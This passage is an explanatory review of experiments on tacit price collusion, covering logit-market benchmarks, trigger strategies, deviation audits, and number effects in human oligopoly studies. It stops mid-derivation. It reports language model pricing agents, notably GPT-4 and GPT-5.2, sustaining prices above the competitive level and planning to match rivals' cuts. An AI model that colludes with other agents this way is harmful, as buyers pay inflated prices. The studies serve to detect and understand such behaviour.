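# How group size, observability and horizon shape emergent collusion among language model agents

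## What is tacit collusion, and how do experiments measure it?

Collusion is coordination among competing firms that leaves buyers paying more than they would under competition. In explicit collusion, firms communicate to coordinate prices, quantities or market shares. In tacit collusion, they coordinate without communicating or making an agreement. Each firm keeps its price above the competitive level because it expects its rivals to react if it undercuts them. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can collude tacitly just by reading each other's price boards.

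Economists have run small markets with human subjects since at least the early 1960s to find out when collusion appears and when it ends. More recently, researchers have replaced the human subjects with language model agents. In these studies, an agent is a language model that chooses a price or quantity each round based on a written prompt, a record of past rounds and sometimes its own notes. Companies have already begun to use such systems for pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists several that have generative AI pricing tools, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu.

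Competition law punishes explicit collusion but not tacit collusion. The usual reasoning is that any rule forbidding firms to watch and match one another would produce errors, though Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, disputes this where algorithms set the prices. Economic theory distinguishes the two kinds of collusion much less sharply. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, point out that no court will enforce a price-fixing deal, so a firm has the same incentive to keep or break it whether or not anyone talked. In many models, the set of possible outcomes is the same with and without talk.

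### Bertrand and Cournot markets

In a Bertrand market, firms choose prices, and buyers then decide how much to buy from each. In a Cournot market, firms choose quantities, and the price adjusts until buyers purchase the total output. Colluding Bertrand firms keep prices high directly, while colluding Cournot firms do so by restricting output.

Experimenters judge whether a price is high by comparing it with two benchmarks. The Nash benchmark, which they use as the competitive level, is the price, quantity or profit in a single round when no firm could earn more by changing only its own choice. The monopoly benchmark is the price, quantity or profit that would result if a single owner of all the firms maximised their joint profit.

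Two firms in a Cournot market can both earn more than the Nash profit by restricting output, but in a single round each can earn even more by expanding output while its rival holds back. Suppose the firms have no costs and the market price equals 100 minus their total output. At the Nash benchmark, each sells 33⅓ units at a price of 33⅓ and earns about 1,111. If each sold 25 units, splitting the monopoly output, the price would rise to 50 and each would earn 1,250. But if one firm sells 25, the other does best by selling 37.5, which earns it about 1,406 and leaves its rival with less than the Nash profit.

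Bertrand markets have the same structure, but the Nash benchmark depends heavily on how similar the products are. When products are identical, the cheapest firm takes every buyer, and undercutting drives the price to or near cost. When buyers see some difference between the products, a firm that charges slightly more keeps some of its customers, and the Nash price is above cost. Firms can therefore earn a profit at prices this literature calls "competitive".

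### A laboratory market with people

Fonseca and Normann's experiment is a good example of a collusion experiment with human subjects. They recruited 168 students and put them in markets of two, four, six or eight firms. Each student played one firm and picked a whole-number price from 0 to 100 every round. A computer simulated 300 buyers, who each wanted one unit and would pay up to 100 for it. Production cost nothing. The firm with the lowest price served all the buyers, firms that tied for the lowest price split them, and the other firms earned nothing. Each student then saw every firm's price and profit for the round.

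Three features of this design are common in experiments with human subjects. Subjects earn real money in proportion to their firm's profit. Here they received a £5 fee plus their accumulated profits, about £13.71 on average for an hour. The groups stay fixed, so a student who undercuts will face the same rivals next round. Subjects also don't know which round will be the last, because each part of the experiment ran for at least 20 rounds, after which a random rule continued it with probability 5/6.

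The continuation probability stands in for patience. Theorists describe a firm's patience with a discount factor $\delta$, the weight between 0 and 1 that the firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. A subject who knows that the next round will happen with probability 5/6 should multiply that round's profit by 5/6, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 5/6. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) traces the method to an experiment that Roth and Murnighan published in 1978.

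Experimenters can study explicit collusion by letting subjects communicate. Fonseca and Normann gave each group one minute of typed chat per round in some parts of their experiment and none in others. With this design, researchers can read every message and be sure that subjects without the chat window did not talk.

### The same market with language models

Fish and colleagues set the pattern for the language model version. Two agents price against each other for 300 periods. In each period the researchers send each agent a prompt with these parts:

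- a goal, in everyday words: set prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run;
- the cost of one unit, and some text to discourage absurdly high prices;
- a history of up to 100 past periods, with every firm's price and the agent's own sales and profit;
- the plans and insights that the agent wrote down in the previous period;
- an instruction to explain its reasoning, update those notes and name a price.

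Each call to a language model is a separate computation, so without the notes the agent would have the numbers but no record of what it had been trying to do. Fish and colleagues let the agents communicate only through their prices. They do not tell the agents that the competitor is a computer program, and they do not mention retaliation or price wars. They also withhold the demand function (the rule that turns prices into sales), so the agents have to infer from the history how buyers respond.

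Later studies trim or extend this design. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cuts the history to 20 rounds and limits the plan and the insight to 40 words each. An example plan in its prompt template has the agent hold its price at 2.10 and match a rival within one round if the rival drops below 2.00. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a discount factor to the prompt, with an instruction to maximise profit accordingly. This prompted patience differs from the method used with human participants, where a rule about when the game ends creates the discounting. Student participants also keep their profits, whereas agents are only instructed to seek them.

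### A worked example: the two-firm logit market

Most of these studies share one market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used it to test Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which prices pay best, and Fish and colleagues took it over for language models along with its parameters. It is a Bertrand market with logit demand, meaning that firm $i$'s sales follow the formula

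$$q_i=\frac{u_i}{1+\sum_j u_j},\qquad u_i=e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}$$

where $p_i$ is the firm's price and the sum runs over all firms in the market. Product quality $a$ is 2. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing, which has a value of 0 to buyers. The differentiation parameter $\mu$ is 0.25; the closer it gets to zero, the more readily buyers switch over a small price gap. Each unit costs $c = 1$ to make, so a firm's profit is $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. The total number of buyers is 1, which lets one read $q_i$ as a market share. (Fish and colleagues multiply sales by 100 in their prompts, on the view that "80.4 units" reads more naturally than "0.804 units". They also vary the currency scale, and neither change affects the economics.)

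The Nash price balances two effects. Raising the price earns a little more on every sale but drives some buyers away, and with logit demand these cancel when

$$p-c=\frac{\mu}{1-q}.$$

With two identical firms, the solution is a price of about 1.47. Each firm then sells to 47 percent of buyers and earns about 0.223, and the other 6 percent buy nothing.

A single owner of both firms would charge more, because it would lose only the buyers who leave the market, not those who switch between its products. The condition becomes $p-c=\mu/(1-2q)$, where $1-2q$ is the share of buyers who purchase nothing, and the solution is a price of about 1.92. At that price, each firm sells to 36 percent of buyers and earns about 0.337, and 27 percent of buyers purchase nothing.

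### Two indices and what they hide

Raw prices are hard to compare between markets, so researchers place an outcome on a scale between the two benchmarks. Calvano and colleagues do this with profit, and Lee adds a version for price:

$$\text{profit index}=\frac{\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}\qquad\qquad \text{price index}=\frac{p-p^N}{p^M-p^N}$$

The superscripts $N$ and $M$ mark the Nash and monopoly benchmarks. Both indices equal 0 at the Nash benchmark and 1 at the monopoly benchmark. Between the benchmarks they can differ a lot, for example in the logit market when both firms charge the same price.

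| Common price | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (Nash) | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.435 | 0.304 | 0.502 | 0.709 |
| 1.80 | 0.408 | 0.327 | 0.724 | 0.905 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.365 | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.35 | 0.165 | 0.223 | 1.940 | 0 |

The 1.80 row comes from Keppo and colleagues, who ran ten markets with two patient agents each. Prices settled at 1.80 on average, which is about 0.72 of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The profit index is higher, at about 0.90, because the last few cents on the way to the monopoly price bring the firms hardly any extra profit, although buyers still pay them. Keppo and colleagues report the result as a price 22 percent above the competitive level. The full monopoly price in this market is only about 31 percent above that level.

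The bottom row shows a different problem, which is that the profit index can miss very high prices. If both firms' prices drift up to 2.35, so many buyers give up that each firm earns only its Nash profit. The profit index is then zero, the same as if both firms charged the Nash price of 1.47, even though buyers pay far more than any cartel would charge. Lee warns about this and therefore reports both indices.

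The benchmarks also depend on the market. In Lee's four-firm version of the same market, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05, so a price of 1.80 scores about 0.65 on the price index instead of 0.72. Comparing small and large groups therefore requires recomputing the benchmarks for each group size.

Both indices measure only the outcome, so they can't show why the price is high. Agents might keep the price high because they expect punishment for cutting it, or because they never discovered that a cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues insist that economists should reserve the word "collusion" for prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment.

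### The trigger strategy and the critical discount factor

Suppose both firms in the logit market charge 1.92. If one keeps that price, the other earns the most in a single round by cutting its price to about 1.66. It then takes 62 percent of buyers and its profit rises from 0.337 to about 0.412, while its rival's profit falls to about 0.201. The high price is therefore not an equilibrium in a one-round market.

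In a repeated market the rival gets to answer. The simplest answer in theory is the trigger strategy, also called grim trigger:

1. Charge the collusive price in the first round.
2. Keep charging it as long as every firm has done so in every past round.
3. After any departure, charge the Nash price in every later round.

The threat in step 3 is believable because neither firm can gain by deviating from the Nash price while the other charges it. If firms care enough about the future, the response counts as enforcement, meaning a reaction by rivals that makes a price cut unprofitable. We can calculate how much is enough with a few lines of algebra.

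Write $\pi^C$ for the profit per round from colluding, $\pi^D$ for the one-round profit from the best undercut, and $\pi^N$ for the Nash profit. A firm that colludes forever collects $\pi^C$ every round, which is worth $\pi^C/(1-\delta)$ today. A firm that undercuts collects $\pi^D$ once and then $\pi^N$ in every later round. Colluding is at least as good when

$$\frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;\pi^D+\frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}.$$

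Multiplying through by $1-\delta$ and collecting the terms in $\delta$ gives

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N}.$$

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest discount factor at which the threat of punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. Its numerator is the one-time gain from cheating. Its denominator is that gain plus what the firm loses in each round of punishment. For the monopoly price in the logit market it comes to

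$$\frac{0.412-0.337}{0.412-0.223}\approx 0.39,$$

in line with the figure of about 40 percent that Calvano and colleagues give. They set $\delta$ at 0.95 in their baseline, and Keppo and colleagues write the same number into the prompts of their patient agents. At 0.95, colluding forever at the monopoly price is worth about 6.75 and undercutting about 4.65, so the threshold is nowhere near binding.

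The critical discount factor depends on the price the firms are trying to sustain. Holding a price of 1.80 requires a discount factor of only about 0.26, because firms are less tempted to undercut a lower price. It also depends on which prices a cheating firm can choose. Keppo and colleagues derive the same formula in a simplified model where a firm can charge only the collusive price or the Nash price. Under that restriction, a cheating firm in the logit market would have to cut its price from 1.92 to 1.47. That is a deeper cut than it would want, so the critical discount factor falls to about 0.21. The agents in these experiments can choose nearly any price, so 0.39 is the better benchmark for them.

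The formula also assumes that firms remember past prices, since a firm without memory cannot punish a price cut, and that they notice a cut when it happens. If they can miss one, the threshold rises. In these markets, it also rises with the number of firms. In Fonseca and Normann's market with identical products, the threshold for two firms is 1/2, because a firm that cheats doubles its profit for one round and then earns nothing. The continuation probability of 5/6 is well above that threshold.

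Experimenters do not program the trigger strategy into language model agents or instruct human subjects to use it, and real punishments may well be gentler. Calvano and colleagues found that their Q-learning programs cut prices for a limited time after a deviation and then gradually raised them again. The critical discount factor shows when firms using the trigger strategy could sustain collusion, but it does not predict that they will.

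### Why theory cannot settle the matter

With a discount factor of 0.95, the trigger strategy can sustain the monopoly price of 1.92. It can also sustain any lower common price down to the Nash level, because each of these has a critical discount factor below 0.39. Charging 1.47 in every round, regardless of past play, is an equilibrium too. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that repeated play can support almost any division of profits that leaves each player better off than it could guarantee itself alone, if players are patient enough.

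Having so many equilibria creates a practical problem for the firms. Even if all of them would like to collude, they have to settle on the same price without discussing it, and each has to guess whether the others are trying to collude. It also means that the theory rules out very little. The theory is consistent with a group of agents pricing at the Nash level for a thousand rounds, and also with a group reaching the monopoly price.

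So researchers have to observe what actual players do, and records of real cartels are a poor source. As Fonseca and Normann note, those records cover only firms that formed an illegal cartel, were caught and were prosecuted, which may be an unrepresentative sample. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the number of firms, the information players see and the chance of another round, and can change one while holding the others fixed.

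Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-choice game with the same conflict between joint and private gain as the pricing market. People cooperated more often when the discount factor was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. But cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was also worthwhile for a player with serious doubts about what the other would do.

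## Do language model agents collude, or do their prices only look that way?

Two language model agents told to maximise long-run profit in the two-firm logit market often end up charging more than the Nash price. Fish and colleagues reported this in January 2024, and their revision of August 2026 repeats the result with a newer model. Whether the agents are colluding also depends on what would happen to one that undercut the other, which can't be observed in a market where neither does.

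### High prices, and prompts that move them

Fish and colleagues first checked which models could set a sensible price with no competitor. Of five candidates, only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so in all three runs. The check is useful because a model that can't price well alone might overcharge in a duopoly by mistake rather than through collusion.

They then ran 42 two-firm markets with GPT-4, 21 with each of two prompt openings. Both openings make long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The "profit prompt" (P1 in the study) also tells the agent not to do anything that undermines profitability. The "undercutting prompt" (P2) allows risky or aggressive exploration and mentions that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume.

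Over the last 50 of 300 periods, both prompts produced prices above the Nash price of 1.47. The average price was 1.69 with the undercutting prompt, a price index of about 0.48. Prices were clearly higher with the profit prompt, and in some runs they exceeded the monopoly price of 1.92. Total profits with that prompt were close to the monopoly level.

The market was the same in both halves. The undercutting prompt includes a fact about demand that the profit prompt leaves out, but the agents already knew it. When Fish and colleagues gave fresh agents each prompt and asked whether a product priced below the competitor's typically sells more, all 20 answers under each prompt were yes. So the wording seems to change what the agents attend to rather than what they know.

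Wording that sounds more important can have no visible effect. Fish and colleagues rewrote the undercutting prompt to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, which should make collusion less attractive. The average price went from 1.689 to 1.685. (This is a weak test of patience, since the sentence gives no rate and a discount factor of 0.99 would satisfy it.)

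The two prompts also lead to different prices with another model, but the price levels are not the same. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices and profits with the profit prompt. But only 76 percent of those runs ended above the Nash price, and only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below Nash. Whether language model agents price above the competitive level therefore depends on the model and the prompt.

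Fish and colleagues also ran the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2025. The average price was 1.79, a price index of about 0.70, but the profit index was only about 0.43. If both firms had charged 1.79 in every run, the profit index would have been about 0.89. Prices must therefore have varied a lot around the average, with some agents charging so much that they reduced their own profit, or charging a different price from their rival.

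### Evidence that the agents avoid price wars

To find out why an agent would keep its price high, Fish and colleagues examined the plans that their GPT-4 agents wrote each period. Out of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents with the profit prompt wrote about 60 percent of these.

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affect prices. They rewound each market to various points in periods 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and had it choose a price again. Across 3,024 of these choices, prices were on average 0.039 higher than in the original runs, or about 9 percent of the distance from Nash to monopoly. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices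 by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain changes in opposite directions, so the content of the plan affects prices.

Fish and colleagues also measured how an agent's price varied with its rival's price in the previous period. When the rival's price had been 10 cents higher, the agent's price was about 1 cent higher with the profit prompt and about 0.2 cents higher with the undercutting prompt. They interpreted the pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, and the response as stronger where prices were higher.

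One of their own results fits less well. When an agent with the profit prompt faced one with the undercutting prompt, the second agent charged less and earned more. The first agent charged less than it did in markets where both had the profit prompt, but not enough to remove its rival's advantage. This suggests that any punishment was mild. It doesn't show whether undercutting was profitable, because that depends on what the second agent would have earned by keeping its price up.

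### A baseline with an open model

Keppo and colleagues used the same market but a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which they ran on their own hardware. Each agent's prompt includes the discount factor, the number of sellers and the current round. When the researchers tested a single agent as a monopolist without showing it the demand function, it came within 1 percent of the monopoly price.

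All of their conditions share the same procedure:

- The researchers make 10 independent runs per condition.
- A run ends once prices have "converged", meaning that for 100 rounds in a row no two sellers' prices differ by more than 5 percent of the lowest price.
- A run that never converges stops at round 1,000.

Two firms can satisfy the convergence rule at the Nash price as easily as at the monopoly price, so convergence does not show that the price is high. The rule is also fairly loose, since at a price of 1.80 it allows a gap of 9 cents, a fifth of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices. Where a condition did not converge, Keppo and colleagues report the lowest price in round 1,000, averaged over runs, so those figures are not quite comparable with the rest.

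The baseline is the pair of patient agents, whose prices settled at 1.80, 22 percent above the Nash price. All 10 runs converged, after 195 rounds on average, and the standard deviation of the price was only 0.027. Two agents prompted with a discount factor of 0 converged at 1.47, almost exactly the Nash price.

That contrast is better evidence for collusion than the high price alone. If the patient agents had failed to notice that a lower price earns more this round, agents told to care only about this round should have missed it too. But the contrast doesn't show that patient agents would punish a rival for undercutting, since they might keep their prices high because they expect punishment that would never come.

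### How to test for enforcement

Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that none of this evidence establishes collusion in Calvano and colleagues' strict sense. We still need to know whether, if one agent cut its price, the other would respond in a way that made the cut unprofitable.

Prices that move together can't answer this, because even a firm that ignores the future follows its rival down part of the way. Differentiating the condition for the Nash price gives such a firm's response to a small change in the rival's price:

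$$\frac{dp_i}{dp_j}=\frac{q_i\,q_j}{1-q_i}.$$

At the Nash benchmark each firm sells to 47 percent of buyers, so a firm lowers its price by about 0.42 for every unit its rival does. It does this because it has fewer customers, not to threaten the rival. Tran and Yu show that this response can be mistaken for punishment, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They told its agents to care only about current profit, which left them no reason to punish anyone. The regression used on the GPT-4 markets still gave a coefficient of 0.21 on the rival's last price, twice the figure for GPT-4 with the profit prompt.

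Their alternative is an audit with four parts.

In the deviation test, the researchers copy a running market, including both agents' histories and notes. They lower one agent's price in the copy for a single period, then let both versions continue. The cut is either 10 percent or whatever would earn that agent the most that period. Suppose both agents charge 1.81 and the researchers lower one agent's price to 1.63 in the copy. If the other agent charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, which is recorded as a response of 1 per unit of the cut.

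Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so the two versions could drift apart by chance. Tran and Yu therefore use the same random seeds in both, which should make the answers identical until the cut changes what the agents see. They checked this by copying markets without forcing a cut. Models they ran on their own servers gave the same answer in 94 to 98 percent of calls. Through OpenAI's interface, where seeds make answers only approximately repeatable, the figure was 23 to 45 percent, so results for those models are noisier.

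In a placebo test, researchers rerun the experiment with agents that have no reason to collude, such as agents told that future profit doesn't count. If these agents price just as high, or respond to price cuts just as strongly, concern for future profit can't explain the behavior.

Rescaling the currency so that all costs and values are ten times larger also multiplies the Nash and monopoly prices by ten, so the price index of any equilibrium, collusive or competitive, stays the same. The index does change for an agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost. At the original scale, its cost is 1 and its price of 1.50 has an index of 0.06. With a cost of 10, it charges 10.50 where the Nash price is 14.73, and the index drops to −0.94.

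The audit also needs a positive control to show that it detects agents known to punish price cuts. Tran and Yu told agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to hold the monopoly price and to answer any cut with a period at the Nash price. These agents responded by 1.72 per unit, and the cut lost money.

### Which agents punish

The table shows selected results from the pricing market. Qwen3-0.6B is a very small model that Tran and Yu trained further with reinforcement learning, using the firm's profits as the reward. The other language models acted only on their prompts.

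| Agent | Price index | Price index, currency ×10 | Rival's response per unit of cut | Does the best one-round cut pay? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 0.73 | not run | 1.30 | no | punish |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 13.12 | 5.08 | 0.00 | yes | anchored |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 0.06 | −0.94 | 0.00 | unclear | fixed markup |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a copycat | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.00 | yes | deterred |
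| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheater | 1.16 | 0.83 | 1.00 | no | punishes in 4 of 9 training runs |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | 0.09 | yes | anchored |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.23 | unclear | anchored, near Nash |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | not run | 1.01 | unclear | punishes |

Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning programs punish a rival that cuts its price. They cut their own price by more than the rival did, and the rival loses. But they also cut their price after a rival raises its own, so they seem to react to any departure from the usual prices, not specifically to cheating. In a simulated financial market, the same kind of program came within 14 percent of the cartel outcome without reacting to deviations at all. Tran and Yu trace that to a learning bias, in which random noise leads the program to give up on aggressive trades too early.

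Trained models provide the clearest case against judging collusion by price. One version of Qwen3-0.6B trained against a copycat, a scripted rival that charged whatever the agent had charged the period before. Another trained against a cheater, which cut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all periods. Tran and Yu then paired each version with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged 2.00, twice their cost, in nearly every period, and both earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit.

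But in the copycat-trained pair, a 10 percent cut brought no response, and the deviator gained 0.39 of a period's Nash profit. The agents had learned to avoid price cuts against a rival that was no longer present. In the cheater-trained pair shown in the table, the other firm matched the cut in full and the deviator lost 0.18. Nobody could have distinguished the two pairs by their prices or profits, and prices varied too little for a regression to reveal the difference.

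Even the second pair's enforcement was weak. Price cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable, because the firms' price of 2.00 was above the monopoly price. Only four of nine training runs produced enforcing pairs, and with so few runs the true share could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent.

None of the trained models learned, unaided, to respond to cheating with a costly price war, apparently because they almost never tried it. A price war would have deterred the cheater and been profitable overall. Each training run included roughly 40,000 responses to cheating, of which only 5 to 23 were price wars. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to use price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but with about 30 times as much experience. If this holds more widely, we should expect language models to enforce high prices by matching cuts rather than by reverting permanently to Nash pricing, as the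 trigger strategy assumes.

Prompted open models mostly didn't punish price cuts. With Tran and Yu's prompt, six open models gave price indices from 0.26 to 2.02, which would look like anything from mild to extreme collusion. Only Qwen3-32B responded to rivals' price cuts with larger cuts than a firm maximising current profit would make, and it did so even when told that the future didn't count.

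A tenfold change in the currency unit moved the price index in six of seven cases (one model ran both with and without reasoning). The index for Microsoft's Phi-4, for instance, fell from 0.85 to −0.09. This is a sign of anchoring, where a model's answer stays close to a salient number whether or not that number is relevant. The anchor can be twice the cost or any price in the prompt. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." without explanation, the untrained Qwen3-0.6B opened at exactly 1.34 about half the time, and its median price fell from 8.60 to 1.55. Most of the trained versions opened at 1.34 nearly every time, and 12 of 19 then stayed there.

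Anchoring could affect the earlier experiments too. Fish and colleagues used three currency scales, so their results don't depend on one lucky choice of unit. But they divided the prices by the scale and pooled them, and the pooled average can hide different behaviour at each scale.

### The case of GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 is the exception among the prompted pricing agents. Tran and Yu ran it in eight markets of 100 periods, with the profit prompt and the same note system as the GPT-4 experiments. After a 10 percent price cut, the rival lowered its price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, whereas a firm maximising current profit would have lowered it by 0.37. Agents told to ignore the future lowered theirs by 0.45, and only for one period.

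The eight markets ended with very different prices. Two settled at cartel-like prices of about 1.81 and 1.87. One settled near 2.56, so far above the monopoly price that the firms earned only 61 percent of the Nash profit. Two settled at low prices, one had firms charging very different prices, and in two, prices were still falling when the run ended. Average profit was 1.14 times the Nash level, but the difference was not statistically significant. This spread also helps explain the low profit index in Fish and colleagues' runs with the same model.

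In the two cartel-like markets, the agents' plans explain the behaviour. They include instructions to match a competitor's price cut in the next round and not to go below it. Tran and Yu returned to the market at 1.81 and kept its prices, history and plans, but changed the objective to current profit only. The agent could still read its plan to match cuts, but it now lowered its price by only 0.40 for each unit of a competitor's cut. The matching therefore depended on the agent valuing future profit, rather than on habit or blind obedience to its notes.

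Matching can make a price cut unprofitable, as enforcement requires. From a price of 1.81, a 10 percent cut gains the deviator 0.18 of a Nash profit in that round. If the rival matches the cut for one period while the deviator returns to its old price, the deviator loses 0.42 in the next round, for a net loss of 0.24. That is enough to deter a cut, though it is much milder than a price war. But a rival that followed only its own current interest would already reduce the gain to about zero. Cuts also lost money in the tests with the changed objective, partly because the deviator's own later prices changed. Tran and Yu therefore base their verdict on the size of the response, not on the deviator's losses. I think GPT-5.2's behaviour is good evidence of strategic matching, but weaker evidence of a cartel held together by punishment.

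These tests also change what we can infer from agents' written reasoning. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses and did retaliate, while open models mentioned them in up to 16 percent and did not retaliate. The inserted plans in Fish and colleagues' experiment show that thinking about price wars can raise an agent's own price, but the agent may be trying to avoid a price war that its rival would never start.

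The audit forces cuts that last only one period, so it could miss an agent that tolerates a single cut but punishes repeated ones. Tran and Yu also chose the two cartel-like markets for closer study after seeing their prices, and they audited only one frontier model in the pricing market. They tested the newer GPT-5.5 only in trading, where it played the Nash equilibrium. They did not audit GPT-4 or Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek model, so it is unknown whether those agents enforce their prices.

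### When the cause of a high price matters

Keppo and colleagues anticipate the objection and argue that elevated prices harm consumers whatever process produces them. They add that we can't know what executives are thinking either, and competition authorities manage by targeting conduct.

To measure the harm in a given market, we need the price, not the seller's reason for choosing it. A buyer who pays 2.00 is no better off if the seller was defaulting to round numbers instead of colluding.

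The second point is less convincing, because a deviation test is a test of conduct. Tran and Yu count any sufficient response to a price cut as enforcement, even a mechanical rule that copies the rival's price, so they don't need to know what the agent is thinking. Researchers can also run a pair of agents from the same moment twice, once with a price cut and once without, which they can't do with a pair of executives.

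The cause of a high price matters most for predicting how the price will respond when the market changes. If punishment sustains the price, adding firms, hiding rivals' prices or shortening the game should each make it harder to sustain, as the critical discount factor implies. If the price comes from a fixed rule, there is no reason to expect any of these changes to affect it.

Agents that follow a fixed rule and ignore how many rivals they have can still seem to collude more or less as firms are added, because the benchmarks change even when the prices don't. In the logit market, agents that always charge 2.00 would have a price index of 1.17 with two firms and 0.93 with four, which looks like weaker collusion. If they always charged 1.50, the index would rise from 0.06 to 0.24, which looks like stronger collusion.

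An agent can't match a price cut it doesn't see, so hiding rivals' prices should undermine the kind of matching that GPT-5.2 did. Hiding them should make no difference to an agent that sets its price at twice its cost. But a rival's price may also act as an anchor, so removing it from the prompt could change what an agent charges even if the agent isn't using it to monitor the rival.

Existing placebo tests already show that models respond differently to a shorter game. Telling GPT-5.2 agents to ignore the future lowered their price index from 1.23 to 0.01, and Keppo and colleagues' agents likewise dropped to the Nash price. But Qwen3-8B's index was 1.86 with the long-run goal and 2.16 without it, a difference well within the noise.

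If agents charge less when future profits don't count, that doesn't prove they punish rivals for cutting prices. The copycat-trained agents learned to charge the monopoly price when their training counted future profits and the Nash price when it didn't, as a theory of punishment would predict. But when Tran and Yu put one of them in a market with a cheater-trained agent and forced the cheater-trained agent to cut its price by 10 percent, the copycat-trained agent didn't respond, and the cut was profitable.

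## Why do people collude less as the number of firms grows?

In laboratory experiments, two people running competing firms often keep the price above the Nash level, but four people rarely do. This number effect is one of the most reliable findings in the field, but its cause is less certain. We need to know the cause to predict whether non-human players will show the effect too.

### From two firms to eight

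The best-known experiment is *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004), in which subjects chose quantities for 25 rounds in fixed groups of two to five. In Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000), subjects chose prices for identical products and faced randomly drawn rivals in each of ten rounds.

In *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies*, Orzen (2025, first published in 2008) chose a market where single-round theory can predict higher prices with more firms. Some groups stayed together and others changed every round.

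*Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (Horstmann, 2016) put the results of these and other studies on a common scale and added new experiments. The table shows the price index, which is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Experiment | Firms choose | Groups | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms | More firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huck, Normann and Oechssler | quantities | fixed | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.11 (five) |
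| Dufwenberg and Gneezy | prices | changing | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 | – |
| Fonseca and Normann, no chat | prices | fixed | 0.50 | – | 0.06 | 0.03 (six), 0.01 (eight) |
| Orzen | prices | fixed | 0.35 | – | −0.03 | – |
| Orzen | prices | changing | 0.11 | – | −0.01 | – |
| Horstmann | prices | fixed | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.43 | – |
| Horstmann | quantities | fixed | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.28 | – |

In every row of the table, collusion is lower with four firms than with two, but its level varies a lot between rows. Four firms in Horstmann's price-setting markets colluded about as much as two did in the Huck experiment, so the number of firms alone does not determine how collusive a market is.

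Researchers took longer to distinguish three-firm markets from four-firm markets. When Horstmann pooled the earlier studies, two-firm markets scored 26 to 35 points higher than three-firm markets on a 100-point scale, depending on the index. The gap between three and four firms ranged from −2 to 5 points and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Horstmann then ran 60-round markets with 212 students. In the price-setting markets, the monopoly price was always 50, while the Nash price was 25 with two firms, 16.5 with three and 12.5 with four. Average prices were about 46, 37 and 29. The gap between three and four firms was still not significant on the price index, which corrects for the falling Nash price. The result was the same when another 84 students played markets with one stronger firm.

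Unlike the thesis, the later article *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) found, with 368 participants, that collusion falls at each step from two to three to four firms. The thesis estimates were already in that direction, so the larger sample probably explains the different conclusion.

### A bigger temptation to cheat

One explanation is that cheating on a larger cartel pays better, which tends to raise the critical discount factor, $\delta^*=(\pi^D-\pi^C)/(\pi^D-\pi^N)$, where $\pi^D$ is the profit from cheating, $\pi^C$ the profit from colluding and $\pi^N$ the Nash benchmark profit.

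For price-setting firms with identical products, let the monopoly profit be $\Pi$. Each of $n$ colluding firms earns $\Pi/n$. A firm that undercuts very slightly takes the whole market and earns about $\Pi$, and in every later round it earns nothing. So

$$\delta^*=\frac{\Pi-\Pi/n}{\Pi-0}=1-\frac1n.$$

The Cournot case takes a little more work. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is $A$ minus total output.

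1. The colluding firms split the monopoly output $A/2$ and sell it at $A/2$, so each earns $\pi^C=A^2/4n$.
2. At the Nash benchmark each firm produces $A/(n+1)$ and earns $\pi^N=A^2/(n+1)^2$.
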